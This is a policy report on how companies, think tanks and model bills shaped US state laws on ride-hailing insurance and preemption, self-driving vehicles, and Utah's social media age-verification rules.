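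Dave Jones, California's insurance commissioner, proposed in April 2014 that regulators divide a trip into three periods and require $1 million of insurance in each. Later laws kept the three periods but required less insurance while a driver waits for a ride request. In the table, the smaller amounts are for each injured person, for all injuries in one accident, and for property damage.

| Stage of the trip | Jones's proposal, April 2014 | ALEC draft, December 2014 | Compromise bill, March 2015 |
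|---|---|---|---|
| App on, no ride accepted | $1 million | $50,000 / $100,000 / $30,000 | $50,000 / $100,000 / $25,000 |
| Ride accepted, driving to the passenger | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Passenger aboard | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The compromise bill's amounts match the insurance Uber had bought a year earlier, in March 2014. Uber's cover for the waiting period paid only if the driver's own insurer did not. The bill made an important improvement by removing the need for that insurer to refuse a claim first. Either the driver or the company could buy the cover, but the company's insurer had to pay from the first dollar if the driver's policy had lapsed or fell short. The bill did not require anyone to insure the driver's own car against damage.

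### Four model texts

In 2014, governors vetoed bills backed by ride-hailing companies and bills backed by insurers. Arizona's governor vetoed one that the companies supported because it would have left personal insurers responsible while drivers waited for a fare. Illinois's governor vetoed two that insurers supported, citing local control. In September, California passed a compromise that both sides accepted. It set insurance limits of $50,000, $100,000 and $30,000 for the waiting period and required a further $200,000 policy from the company.

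Lehmann published his study a month later and suggested that other states could copy California. Two of his five recommendations are plainly in the compromise bill, which requires companies to tell drivers what coverage they have and lets personal insurers refuse to cover ride-hailing. This is weak evidence of his influence, because the insurers' Illinois bill had contained both provisions. Lehmann also wanted equal minimum coverage for taxis and ride-hailing cars, and wanted to let each state's courts decide whether waiting counted as part of a ride, but the compromise bill did neither.

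In December 2014, ALEC's technology task force considered a draft Transportation Network Company Act, named after the legal term for a ride-hailing company. The text, which ALEC Exposed's *Transportation Network Company Act Exposed* reproduces, closely follows Colorado's law from six months earlier. It refers to "this article" and to a subsection (J), neither of which exists in the draft, so the references look like leftovers from a statute.

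The draft exempted the companies from the law on common carriers (businesses that must serve the public on set terms) and put them under the state utilities commission. It was to be the only law governing them, although it did not mention cities. Under the draft, a driver "need not be an employee". It is not known whether ALEC adopted it. Rosebrook found that very few states copied the draft word for word. Colorado, Alaska and Illinois came closest, and Colorado's law was older than the draft.

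In March 2015, Uber agreed terms with State Farm, Farmers, USAA and three insurance trade associations. Their *TNC Insurance Compromise Model Bill* (2015) dealt with insurance and had no clause overriding city rules. Its definitions also provided that a ride-hailing company "shall not be deemed to control, direct or manage" its drivers, unless a written contract provides otherwise. Control is a main legal test of whether a worker is an employee, so the bill also helped the companies on labour law.

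R Street had promoted a compromise of this kind for a year but was not a party to the deal. In an Insurance Journal column, *Major Insurers to Strike Deal to Support Compromise TNC Language*, it wrote that it had heard about the terms from others and had not yet seen the final wording.

In July 2015 the National Council of Insurance Legislators, whose members are state legislators, published its own model act. It combined insurance rules with an exemption from common-carrier law, and sponsors could present it as a policy that legislators, insurers and ride-hailing companies had all accepted. Most legislatures finish their sessions before July, so the act probably helped the 21 states that passed laws in 2016 or later more than the 26 that passed them in 2015.

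All 49 state laws require insurance, in wording very similar to that of these texts and often with the same dollar amounts. Much of what states enacted therefore came from Colorado's legislators and the insurers' negotiations. R Street's study helped explain the problem, but there is little sign that its recommendations changed the outcome.

### Company lobbying and the think tanks

The companies lobbied state legislatures far more than any think tank did. Emails that Borkholder and colleagues obtained show that Uber wrote or co-wrote the original bills in Oregon and Ohio. In Florida, the sponsor's staff sent Uber the first version and called it "our Uber language". An Uber lobbyist in Ohio drafted committee testimony for the bill's sponsors. Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. NELP campaigns against the companies' labour practices, and its researchers picked states where the companies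 had been very active, so these cases may not be typical. But the emails and lobbying records are good evidence even for readers who distrust NELP.

Tax limits on charities' lobbying would have kept most think tanks from matching Uber's, which cost between $820,000 and $1.6 million in Texas alone in the first half of 2017. Uber could also appeal directly to its customers. When Miami-Dade County was considering stricter rules in January 2016, the company emailed every rider in the area with the subject line "Save Uber in Miami-Dade" and a link for writing to their commissioner. The commission's chair withdrew his proposal.

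Rosebrook found that states where the companies had lobbyists did not legislate detectably sooner than the others. Party control and the professionalism of the legislature made no detectable difference either, although Hertel-Fernandez had found that low policy capacity predicted the use of ALEC's bills. Only union membership clearly mattered, with more unionised states acting later. Her lobbying measure records whether the companies lobbied in a state but not how much, and almost every state legislated within five years, so the models had little variation to explain.

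Rosebrook attributes the companies' success to their choice of subject. States already regulated insurance, so once legislators saw ride-hailing as an insurance problem, the bills went to insurance committees rather than those that deal with cities. Her comparison with home rentals supports this. ALEC's board approved a model bill that would have taken most regulation of Airbnb-style rentals away from cities, but by 2018 only nine states had restricted cities' powers over them. Cities traditionally controlled land use, and states mostly wanted the tax revenue. The ride-hailing laws spread without any known approval from ALEC.

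### Austin

Uber and Lyft launched illegally in Austin in 2014, and the city soon gave them temporary permission to operate. The city council then wrote permanent rules that included fingerprint checks for drivers. Uber and Lyft resisted fingerprinting wherever cities proposed it because it slowed the hiring of new drivers, and nearly half of Uber's drivers left within a year of starting.

Uber directed much of its campaign at Ann Kitchen, the council member who chaired the responsible committee. It added a "Kitchen" option to its app that offered riders a horse and buggy. The companies then spent $8.6 million promoting a replacement ordinance, about $200 for each vote they won. In May 2016 voters kept the council's rules, and two days later both companies stopped operating in the city. Smaller services, including the non-profit RideAustin, complied with the fingerprint rule and took over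 much of the business.

The companies had also been lobbying the Texas legislature since at least 2015. In 2017 Uber had 26 lobbyists working on House Bill 100, which gave the state sole authority over ride-hailing. Officials from Austin, Dallas, El Paso, Houston and San Antonio opposed it. One longtime lobbyist told Borkholder and colleagues that it was "a pure industry bill". The legislature passed the bill in May 2017, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin.

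| Rule | Austin | Houston | House Bill 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint check | Yes | Yes | No |
| City permit for each driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicle standards beyond the state inspection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on drivers' hours | 12 in 24 | 12 in 24 | None |
| Limit on surge pricing | Yes | No | No |

Uber had also threatened to leave Houston over fingerprinting, but it was still operating there when the state law removed the rule. That suggests it could work with fingerprint checks in a big market. The Austin episode also shows how little a local vote counts against a state legislature. The companies lost the city vote despite spending far more than their opponents, then won a year later in the legislature, because Austin's voters are a small minority of the state's.

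### How many states overrode their cities

The two main counts of these laws differ because their authors asked slightly different questions.

| | Borkholder and colleagues, January 2018 | Rosebrook, end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| States with a ride-hailing law | 48 | 49 |
| States that overrode cities | 41, explicitly or by implication, in whole or in part | 38 explicitly; 4 more leave regulation to a state utilities commission |
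| States that settled drivers' status | 25 presume or declare that drivers are not employees; 4 use ALEC's "need not be" wording; 11 exempt drivers from particular labour laws | At least 27, plus Arizona and Kentucky through separate laws |

The figures in the first row differ because of Vermont's 2018 law. The preemption figures differ because NELP included states whose laws restrict cities only partly or by implication, while Rosebrook counted explicit bans and listed the utilities commissions separately. A city may have no power to regulate ride-hailing in either case.

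Laws on drivers' employment status are harder to count. A law can declare that drivers are not employees, provide that they need not be, or only exempt them from workers' compensation. NELP's categories overlap, so adding them up would count some states twice. Rosebrook includes Colorado, whose law has the weaker "need not be" wording. About half the states clearly settled the question in the companies' favour, and several others did so in part.

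### The case against uniform rules, and for them

Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call Uber's regulatory success "challenger capture". Uber was a newcomer, whereas most accounts of capture describe an established industry controlling its regulator. It first ignored the existing rules and then obtained separate ones, while taxis stayed under the old system. Customers and drivers had little power of their own, and Uber mobilised them when their interests matched the company's. Drivers gained less than customers did, and their employment disputes mostly went to court, where their lawyers had not succeeded by 2018.

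Borkholder and colleagues go further, arguing that the companies manufactured local crises by threatening to withdraw a popular service so that legislators would step in. Their evidence about the companies' tactics is convincing. But people also used Uber because they were fed up with taxis, as the report acknowledges, and legislators had reason to fear losing a service that voters liked.

Supporters of state rules argued that a patchwork of city regulations raised costs and made it harder for drivers and riders to use the service. They also distrusted cities' motives. *Regulation Uber Alles*, a free-market critique, describes the taxi trade as a set of city-approved cartels. Lehmann pointed to the jitneys, private cars that began carrying passengers for a nickel in 1914. At their peak, 62,000 jitneys operated in 175 American cities, but streetcar companies and local officials regulated them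 out of existence. Some cities' rules in 2014 supported this argument. New Orleans required limousine operators to own at least two stretch limousines, and Birmingham, Alabama, made ride-hailing drivers charge the same minimum fares as taxis.

NELP replied that businesses routinely deal with local differences, and that a company able to change its prices every few minutes can follow a city's rules. It proposed that states set minimum standards and let cities set stricter ones.

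The case for uniformity is strongest on insurance, because states already regulated it and a policy has to cover drivers when they cross city boundaries. It is weaker on background checks, which a company can run separately for each city. It does not justify the clauses on employment status, because cities did not decide who counted as an employee. Those clauses also got the least public scrutiny. NELP's researchers could not find a public hearing on the 2017 Florida or Texas bills at which a legislator or a company raised employment status.

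### What has lasted

The preemption clauses have mostly lasted. Rosebrook's table ends in 2018, and states may have amended individual clauses since, but the Texas and Florida clauses appear to still be in force in 2026. Other states have added new ones. Washington let its cities regulate ride-hailing until 2022, when a statewide driver law barred them from adding their own rules. Minnesota, whose 2015 law covered only insurance, overrode its cities in 2024 after Minneapolis set minimum pay for drivers and Uber and Lyft threatened to leave. New York City is the main exception. The state's 2017 law let the city keep regulating its own ride-hailing market, and in 2018 the city capped the number of cars.

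Drivers' status as independent contractors has lasted too, but states have attached more conditions to it. California passed a law in 2019 that would have made most ride-hailing drivers employees. Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that kept drivers as contractors but guaranteed minimum pay for time spent on trips. Voters approved it in 2020, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2024. Washington's legislature made a similar trade in 2022, giving drivers minimum pay, sick leave and workers' compensation in return for uniform state rules.

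Collective bargaining took longer because independent contractors who agree on prices can break federal antitrust law. Seattle gave drivers bargaining rights in 2015, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the city's ordinance was not exempt from that law. States are in a stronger position than cities because federal courts allow them to replace competition with regulation that they actively supervise.

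Massachusetts voters approved bargaining rights for drivers in November 2024. Uber and Lyft did not campaign against the measure, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Drivers in Massachusetts Form First US Ride-Share Union* (2026). They had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general that June, agreeing to pay drivers at least $32.50 an hour for time on trips, and had dropped their own ballot measure on contractor status. In May 2026 the state certified a union for the whole industry, the first of its kind in the country, as PBS News reported in *Uber, Lyft drivers in Massachusetts certify first statewide ride-hailing union* (2026).

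California passed a similar law on driver unions in October 2025, alongside a bill that cut the uninsured-motorist cover that the companies had to buy. A union there must show that 30 percent of active drivers have chosen it, or win an election, according to the Times of San Diego. In August 2026 Illinois became the third state to authorise driver unions. Drivers remain contractors in all three states, so these laws avoid the old dispute over whether drivers are employees, as the CHRO Association noted in *Platform Worker Unionization Gains Ground in the States* (2026).

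Think tanks have again followed events more than led them. R Street (2018) reported that critics had grown louder about commissions, missing benefits and drivers' unexplained removal from the apps. The Center for American Progress made the progressive case for bargaining laws in *State Rideshare Collective Bargaining Policies Hold Great Promise*, which appeared after Massachusetts had voted but before California acted, so it may have helped the idea spread.

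It is too early to tell whether the bargaining laws will last. MacDonald and Ring (2026), in *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Sign Up for Unionization*, an analysis for the employment law firm Littler, argue that the laws raise significant legal questions that courts have not yet considered. If a court struck them down under federal labour or antitrust law, drivers would lose their bargaining rights but remain contractors, and the companies would keep the statewide rules.

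## Self-driving vehicle laws

Google, which was developing self-driving cars, asked for a law before it needed one, whereas Uber had started operating before it went to legislatures. Nevada passed the first self-driving vehicle law in 2011, and by 2026 more than half the states allowed driverless vehicles. Companies shaped many of these laws. Think tanks published a good deal about them, but only Oklahoma is known to have enacted an ideological group's model text.

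### Google in Nevada

By early 2011 Google's cars had covered more than 100,000 miles in California with a "safety driver" behind the wheel. The company's team thought driverless cars were almost certainly illegal, according to *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (2014), an Associated Press account. Bryant Walker Smith, a Stanford fellow who specialised in the subject, later argued that they were probably legal. But no state had a law on them, and Google feared that legislators who first took up the subject after a bad accident might set the technology back years.

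That January, at a trade show in Las Vegas, David Goldwater, a lobbyist and former Nevada legislator, advised one of the project's leaders to start in Nevada, where the legislature preferred light regulation, and leave California for later. Google hired him. He already had clients in the cab business, which driverless cars might displace, and committee minutes from the Nevada Legislature list him as speaking for Google and two cab companies.

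The governor and other officials took test rides and came away enthusiastic, and Assembly Bill 511 passed before carmakers could influence it. The law left it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for operating driverless cars on public highways and to create a driver's licence endorsement for their operators (Stinnesbeck, 2017, *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles*). Stanford CIS (2011), a law school research centre, warned that the bill's definition of an autonomous vehicle was loose enough to cover a Lexus that could park itself. Its commentator missed Google's role and guessed that a newspaper article had inspired the bill, because the legislature's website listed the article as an exhibit. A month later the New York Times reported that Google had hired Goldwater to promote the bill.

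Google had more influence over the rules than over the statute. DMV staff had a few months to write rules for a technology they did not know, and David Estrada, the legal director for Google's project, travelled to Carson City to help them. The agency's head, Bruce Breslow, credited Estrada with making the rules far shorter and less onerous. Smith described a drafting session at which Google, rather than the DMV, responded to the carmakers' suggestions. "It wasn't always clear who was leading," he said. Hertel-Fernandez's argument about policy capacity in legislatures also fits this agency well.

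California followed in 2012, and Google used the same methods there. Carmakers asked for protection from lawsuits over Google equipment fitted to their cars, and trial lawyers defeated the request. A committee analyst, Howard Posner, argued that the state should not allow cars to drive with no human present until the technology could handle doing so. The sponsor, Senator Alex Padilla, declined to make the change, which Posner took to mean that Google had declined. Padilla said his office always had the final say.

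In 2017 Nevada went further, allowing fully autonomous vehicles that can stop safely when their systems fail and putting robotaxi companies under rules much like those for Uber and Lyft. It also barred local governments from imposing any tax, fee or other requirement on autonomous vehicles, as many states had already done for ride-hailing.

### General Motors' SAVE Act

General Motors (GM) wanted a law that would also limit who could compete. In 2016 Michigan passed the Safe Automated Vehicle (SAVE) Act, a group of bills that GM had helped draft. Under the act, a "SAVE project" is a network of driverless cars that passengers summon through an app, and only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" may run one. GM, Ford and Nexteer, a parts maker, testified in favour. The Senate committee met at Nexteer's premises and approved the bills without opposition, according to the Detroit Regional Chamber's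 *SAVE Act Paves Way for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Michigan* (2016).

Google's car project, by then called Waymo, did not make cars and complained that Michigan's law would shut it out. The legislature responded by widening the definition of a manufacturer. A technology company could qualify if it had built automated vehicles that met federal safety standards, had driven them at least a million miles on American public roads with a test driver, and held at least $10 million of insurance. Smith thought the compromise was so poorly worded that its effect was unclear.

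In early 2017 legislators in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee introduced versions of the bill without that compromise, and Oregon soon had one with a slightly broader definition. In *The SAVe Act*, Lange, Licht and colleagues (2017), antitrust lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, found other provisions that favoured carmakers. The Massachusetts and Tennessee bills required a company to have "distributed" vehicles, which could mean selling them through dealers. Some versions protected manufacturers, but not their rivals, from lawsuits over unauthorised modifications. Michigan's act also required automatic crash notification, with specifications that Lange and colleagues thought resembled GM's OnStar system.

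GM lobbyist Harry Lightsey told the Associated Press, "These bills aren't being introduced at GM's urging." But legislators in four states said GM had asked them to sponsor one, according to *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested* (Lowy, 2017). Emails released under a public-records request show that GM and a lobbying firm it had hired, the Capstone Group, pressed Colorado lawmakers to use the SAVE text. Faith Winter, a Colorado Democrat, said legislators there turned GM down because they did not want to pick winners and losers.

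Lowy also found GM had given $2,000 to $3,500 to each of several sponsors or their committees. The sponsors who commented denied any connection, and the sums are too small to explain much. Jobs may have mattered more. William Ferguson, a Maryland senator, said he hoped GM would expand its transmission plant near Baltimore. He said its lobbyists had told him that a legal framework would make the company look more favourably on the state, but later clarified that GM had made no explicit promise.

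GM defended the restriction on safety grounds. Lightsey argued that one unsafe car from an inexperienced company could turn the public against all self-driving cars. The evidence at the time did not support limiting the bills to carmakers. California's 2016 test reports showed that technology companies had driven hundreds of thousands more autonomous miles than the traditional manufacturers, and that their test drivers took over far less often. GM had bought a technology start-up, Cruise, to get this expertise. Ford had supported the Michigan bills but now joined Lyft, Uber, Volvo and Waymo in a coalition against the copies. Audi objected too, because the bills covered only fully driverless fleets and might exclude its partly automated car.

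As of April 2017, only Michigan had enacted a version of GM's model bill. Of the six states where legislators introduced copies, only Georgia and Tennessee allow driverless vehicles in 2026, and Waymo, which is not a carmaker, carries passengers in Atlanta. Ride-hailing companies had won in legislatures partly because Uber and Lyft wanted the same law. GM's bill divided the self-driving industry, and companies as well connected as GM argued against it to legislators.

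### The think tanks and ALEC

Free-market groups opposed GM as well. *General Motors Wants to Outlaw Silicon Valley Self-Driving Car Competition*, in the libertarian Reason Foundation's magazine *Reason*, called the SAVE Act "crony capitalism". But these groups were also wary of the kind of law Google had sought. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, published one of the first long studies of the subject under the heading *When Robot Cars Arrive, Lawmakers and Regulators Should Steer Clear*. ALEC's *Draft Resolution on Autonomous Vehicle Legislation and Regulation* (2013) would have had states formally oppose any law that restricted innovation in the field.

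Five years later, in September 2018, ALEC adopted a bill of its own, the *Driving Automation System Uniformity Act*, according to ALEC Exposed. The act consists of definitions and one operative section, which gives only the state the power to regulate automated vehicles. Cities and counties may not restrict a vehicle "on the basis of" its automated system, so they can hold a robotaxi to the same speed limit as any other car but cannot ban robotaxis.

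Oklahoma enacted it the following May as the Oklahoma Driving Automation System Uniformity Act. Even after a 2022 amendment, the section in Justia's *2023 Oklahoma Statutes* (2023) shares 25 consecutive words with ALEC's model and has its clauses in the same order. ALEC named the act's Senate author, Micheal Bergstrom, its legislator of the year in 2025. This is far stronger evidence than usual that a model bill became law.

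It does not settle who had the idea. According to Insurance Journal's *Oklahoma Lawmakers Send Autonomous Vehicle Safety Bill to Governor* (2019), the House sponsor, Ryan Martinez, credited an informal group of legislators, officials and companies including Uber and Tesla, which had met in 2018. Both accounts may be true, since a company could have suggested the policy and ALEC supplied the wording. The policy was not new, as eight states already barred local rules in March 2019, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A 2019 Missouri bill had a similar title and purpose but different wording, and Missouri still has no law on automated vehicles.

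No enacted text can be traced to CEI, Reason or R Street. R Street worked mainly on federal bills, and argued in comments to a House subcommittee that Congress should preempt state rules on the design and software of autonomous vehicles. CEI said it was actively involved in developing legislation, but its influence is clearest in a draft by the Uniform Law Commission.

### The uniform act

The Uniform Law Commission first studied self-driving vehicle law before 2015 and started again after CEI urged it to that year. After two more years of drafting, it published the *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019). The act specifies who is the driver of a self-driving car, which most early statutes left vague.

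Its answer is a company called the "automated driving provider". A state registers an automated vehicle only if a provider has declared itself responsible for it. The provider then counts as the driver whenever the automated system is in control, and gets the ticket if the car runs a red light. The state can suspend a vehicle's registration, or stop recognising a provider that breaks the rules. The act does not cover test vehicles or remote driving. Its test for who may be a provider is much more open than GM's:

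| Text | Who may run or answer for driverless vehicles |
|---|---|
| SAVE bills in most other states, 2017 | Motor vehicle manufacturers only |
| Michigan's SAVE Act, 2016 | Manufacturers, and developers with a million test miles, certified vehicles and $10 million of insurance |
| Uniform act, 2019 | A company that helped substantially to develop the system, filed a safety report with the federal regulator, or registered with it as a maker of vehicles or vehicle equipment |

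The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) thought even this was too narrow. Its paper *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* praised most of the draft but objected that a rental firm that bought finished driverless cars would meet none of the three conditions. CEI also wanted a clause overriding city rules, and guessed that the Commission had left one out because the issue was contentious.

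No state appears to have adopted the whole act. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the District of Columbia's transport department, calls it influential. The study's table marks about 11 states as having used terms either from the act or from the six levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. That count is weak evidence of the Commission's influence, since it includes Nevada, whose main law came two years before the act. The act required states to create a new legal person and fit it into their vehicle codes, while ALEC's model bill took up less than two pages and gave companies something they wanted.

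### Where driverless vehicles are legal in 2026

Readers need to know SAE's levels of driving automation to interpret a count of state self-driving laws. At Level 3, a human must take over when the system alerts them. Level 4 vehicles, such as today's robotaxis, need no human driver but work only within limits, such as a mapped part of a city. A Level 5 vehicle could drive itself anywhere.

IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table kept by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, shows the position in July:

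| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Deployment allowed | 27, including Louisiana (commercial vehicles only) and Michigan (on-demand networks) |
| Testing only | 8, plus the District of Columbia |
| One pilot, for driverless vehicles that protect road works | Virginia |
| No specific law or policy | 14 |

MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026) counted 26 states that allowed deployment of autonomous vehicles in April. The conditions vary widely. Arizona and Texas require no more insurance than they do for an ordinary car, while California and Nevada require $5 million. Kansas requires a licensed driver in most driverless vehicles for the first 12 months.

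The most recent table of local preemption, which dates from June 2023 and is reproduced by Buckley and colleagues, marks 17 states as barring local rules. It leaves out Nevada, whose 2017 law clearly bars them, so the total is at least 18. The number may well be higher now, because states such as Kentucky have since legalised driverless vehicles. In states that have not acted, the cities of Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans are drafting ordinances for robotaxis that companies are already testing on their streets, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*.

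### The unions

Carmakers and technology companies did most of the fighting over the early laws. The strongest opponents now are the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which represents many truck drivers, and unions tied to the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. By May 2026 they had helped to stall industry-backed bills in at least eight states that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). Press reports together name Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, New York, Oregon, Virginia and Washington, though other factors may explain why some of these bills stalled. A Teamsters spokesman told Bloomberg Government that the union will oppose any bill without a human operator and "a right for local communities to determine their own regulations".

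The unions have done much worse with their own "driver-in" bills, which would require a trained human in the cab of a self-driving truck. Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Jared Polis of Colorado, both Democrats, have each vetoed such bills twice. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that others failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas in 2025, and that one passed Alaska's House unanimously in 2026 before stalling in the Senate. Each side can therefore stop the other's bills more easily than it can pass its own. This keeps driverless cars off the road in New York but allows them to stay on it in Texas, where the company Aurora has run trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston since May 2025.

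The Teamsters sued California's DMV after it opened the way for self-driving trucks in April 2026, arguing that the agency had not properly analysed the economic effects or given the public enough chance to comment. The industry's trade association called the suit a last-ditch attempt to undermine the regulator. California has so far given Aurora, Gatik and Kodiak permits to test trucks.

### Jobs, safety and local control

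The companies' best safety evidence comes from Waymo. By December 2025, its cars had driven 170 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers over the same distance and 92 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. Brian Norman of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, cited these peer-reviewed figures in *Embracing the future* (2026), a Washington Examiner op-ed against laws that require a person in the cab. He argued that a safety rule should test whether a vehicle drives safely, and that these laws make that question irrelevant.

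The figures are strong evidence for robotaxis but weaker evidence for the trucks that Norman was writing about, because Waymo's cars carry passengers around cities, while a loaded truck on an interstate is heavier and takes longer to stop. Opponents often cite public opinion. In a March 2026 poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, 85 percent of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with autonomous trucks, but the poll did not measure crashes. A better argument for caution is that the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acknowledged in December 2024 that the data and methods for a comprehensive safety standard did not yet exist. In 2026 it told companies to improve how their vehicles deal with police and firefighters.

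A University of Illinois study estimated in July 2026 that driverless trucks could cut transport costs by 35 percent. Much of that saving would presumably come from drivers' pay, so the estimate supports both the industry's case to shippers and the union's fears about jobs. The Teamsters said a California driver-in bill would preserve "hundreds of thousands" of union jobs. Norman compared such bills to "featherbedding", the old railway practice of using work rules to keep jobs that the work no longer required. The industry also says trucking is short of drivers. If so, the first driverless trucks may take few jobs, but a shortage would not protect drivers once the trucks became cheap and common. Polis's 2026 veto message rested mainly on innovation and future safety gains.

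Supporters of statewide rules make the argument they made for ride-hailing, that a vehicle cannot follow a different code in each suburb. Their argument is stronger for self-driving vehicles, because a city rule about sensors or software would change how the vehicle is built. Local rules on where robotaxis may stop, or how many may circulate, raise fewer such problems. The District of Columbia is considering a bill that would cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile, with the proceeds going to its transit system and a fund for affected workers. The companies broadly support the bill, since driverless operation is illegal there now, but they have objected to the cap and the tax.

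State rules can also favor some companies over others, as GM's did. A New Jersey bill would require cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, which would in effect ban Tesla's camera-only robotaxis. Uber fought GM's bill in 2017 because it would have shut out companies that did not make cars. Uber now wants states to require networks that mix robotaxis with human drivers, which would slow Waymo down, Axios reported.

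### The SELF DRIVE Act and the truck proposals

The House passed a SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 that would have limited state regulation of autonomous vehicles, but it never became law. A new bill with the same name reached a House subcommittee in January 2026. It would add a section on autonomous vehicles to the 1966 vehicle safety statute and write SAE's Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation into federal law for the first time, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

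It would also require NHTSA to issue a new kind of safety standard. Existing standards mostly prescribe equipment and how it must perform, while the new one would centre on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a manufacturer's system is safe enough. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes the bill as overriding state and local rules that prohibit the deployment of autonomous passenger vehicles. Its effect would be greatest in places like New York and the District of Columbia, where the law still requires someone in the car, and smallest in the 27 states that already allow deployment. A cap or a mileage tax is not clearly a prohibition, so a company that wanted to overturn one might have to go to court.

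In 2025, Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, proposed a separate bill for trucks that would override state driver-in laws. R Street supported it, arguing that conflicting state rules were stifling interstate commerce. Parts of Fong's plan are now in the BUILD America 250 Act, a bipartisan bill to renew federal transport funding that a House committee approved in spring 2026. The bill would require a safety case from truck makers and let the federal trucking regulator override state laws that it judged stricter than its own rules. That could include a driver-in law in California, if unions won one there.

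The committee left the SELF DRIVE Act out of the transport bill. In the summer of 2026, the Eno Center thought Congress was unlikely to pass rules for passenger vehicles in that session, because neither party had a settled position on drivers' jobs or on overriding the states.

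## Age checks for social media and app stores

The think tanks that wrote about ride-hailing and self-driving cars mostly wanted states to leave companies alone. On children's use of social media, several conservative institutes wanted states to regulate companies, and Utah enacted most of their proposals seven months after publication. Utah then replaced that law before its main duties took effect. Federal judges blocked many similar laws in other states, but since 2025 courts have been more favorable to the states.

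### From a brief to a statute

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) is a pro-marriage think tank in Virginia that had rarely worked on technology. Mothers at one of its events asked for help with their children's phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Teen Online Curbs Give Family Values Groups Some Unlikely Wins* (2024). In August 2022, IFS and the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a religious conservative think tank in Washington, published the brief *Protecting Teens from Big Tech*. Clare Morell of EPPC wrote it with the law professor Adam Candeub, the psychologist Jean Twenge and the sociologist Brad Wilcox.

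Three of them summarised the proposals in *It's Time for States to Protect Teens Online*, an Institute for Family Studies op-ed that first ran in the Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper. They pointed out that teenage depression, self-harm and suicide rose sharply between 2011 and 2019, as social media became almost compulsory for teenagers. The two trends are correlated, but researchers still disagree about how much of the rise social media caused.

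Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, was already worried about the subject and followed Wilcox's posts on X. Within weeks of the brief, Cox called for laws giving parents more control, and he invited Wilcox to speak at a summit in January 2023. A group that included legislators and the head of Cox's Office of Families produced two bills, which Cox signed in March with Wilcox present.

The table compares the brief's proposals with four later texts: Senate Bill 152, the Utah Legislature's *Social Media Regulation Amendments* (2023); a model bill the institutes published that October; and Utah's two replacement laws of 2024, which share a column.

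| | Brief, 2022 | Utah, 2023 | Model bill, 2023 | Utah, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | All users | All account holders | All account holders, by ID or another reliable method | A system at least 95% accurate |
| Parent's consent | To open an account under 18 | Same | Same, with an oath or proof of parenthood | Only to change default privacy settings |
| Parent's access | Full | All posts and messages | Posts, messages, settings and time limits, or supervision tools only | Tools the minor may switch on, for a person the minor chooses |
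| Night shutdown | For example 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. | 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m., unless a parent changes it | None | None required |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, with presumed damages | $2,500 per violation or actual damages | $10,000 or actual damages, plus punitive damages | Only for harm linked to algorithmic feeds |
| Ban under 18 | An option | No | No | No |

The curfew is the best sign of direct influence, because two drafters working separately would be unlikely to choose the same start and end times, both on the half-hour. According to an article published by the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, Cox's signing statement referred to the brief. The Institute for Family Studies claimed only that the brief had inspired the law "in part". Cox told Bloomberg Law that the institute gave valuable input and that the bills also drew on other researchers, including the psychologist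 Jonathan Haidt. Utah added rules that the op-ed did not mention, such as a ban on all advertising in minors' accounts.

*Model Legislation for Age Verification of Social Media* (Candeub, Morell and Toscano, 2023) shares 31 consecutive words with the clause on actual damages in Utah's law, which is seven months older. Text matching that ignored dates would wrongly suggest that Utah copied the model bill. Utah's drafters wrote the law using the institutes' ideas, and the institutes then offered an edited version to other states. By Bloomberg Law's count, at least nine states had adopted some version of the brief's social media proposals by October 2024.

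### Why Utah rewrote its law

In August 2023 a federal judge blocked Arkansas's parental consent law, which was similar to Utah's. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, had brought the case, and it sued Utah too. Jordan Teuscher, who sponsored bills in both years, said that legislators replaced the 2023 laws with ones more likely to survive in court.

Senate Bill 194, the Utah Legislature's *Social Media Regulation Amendments* (2024), dropped the requirement for parental consent to open an account. Companies would instead have to give minors the most private settings by default and switch off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications. The 2023 law had exempted 20 kinds of online service, from email to genealogical research, while the new one exempted three. The law firm Covington (2024) noted that the new law gave individuals no right to sue. A companion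 law, the Utah Legislature's *Social Media Amendments* (2024), still let individuals sue for harm from excessive use. A company can defend itself by limiting minors' hours, restricting overnight use, disabling addictive features and getting a parent's permission. Several of the brief's proposals therefore remained in law as ways to avoid liability.

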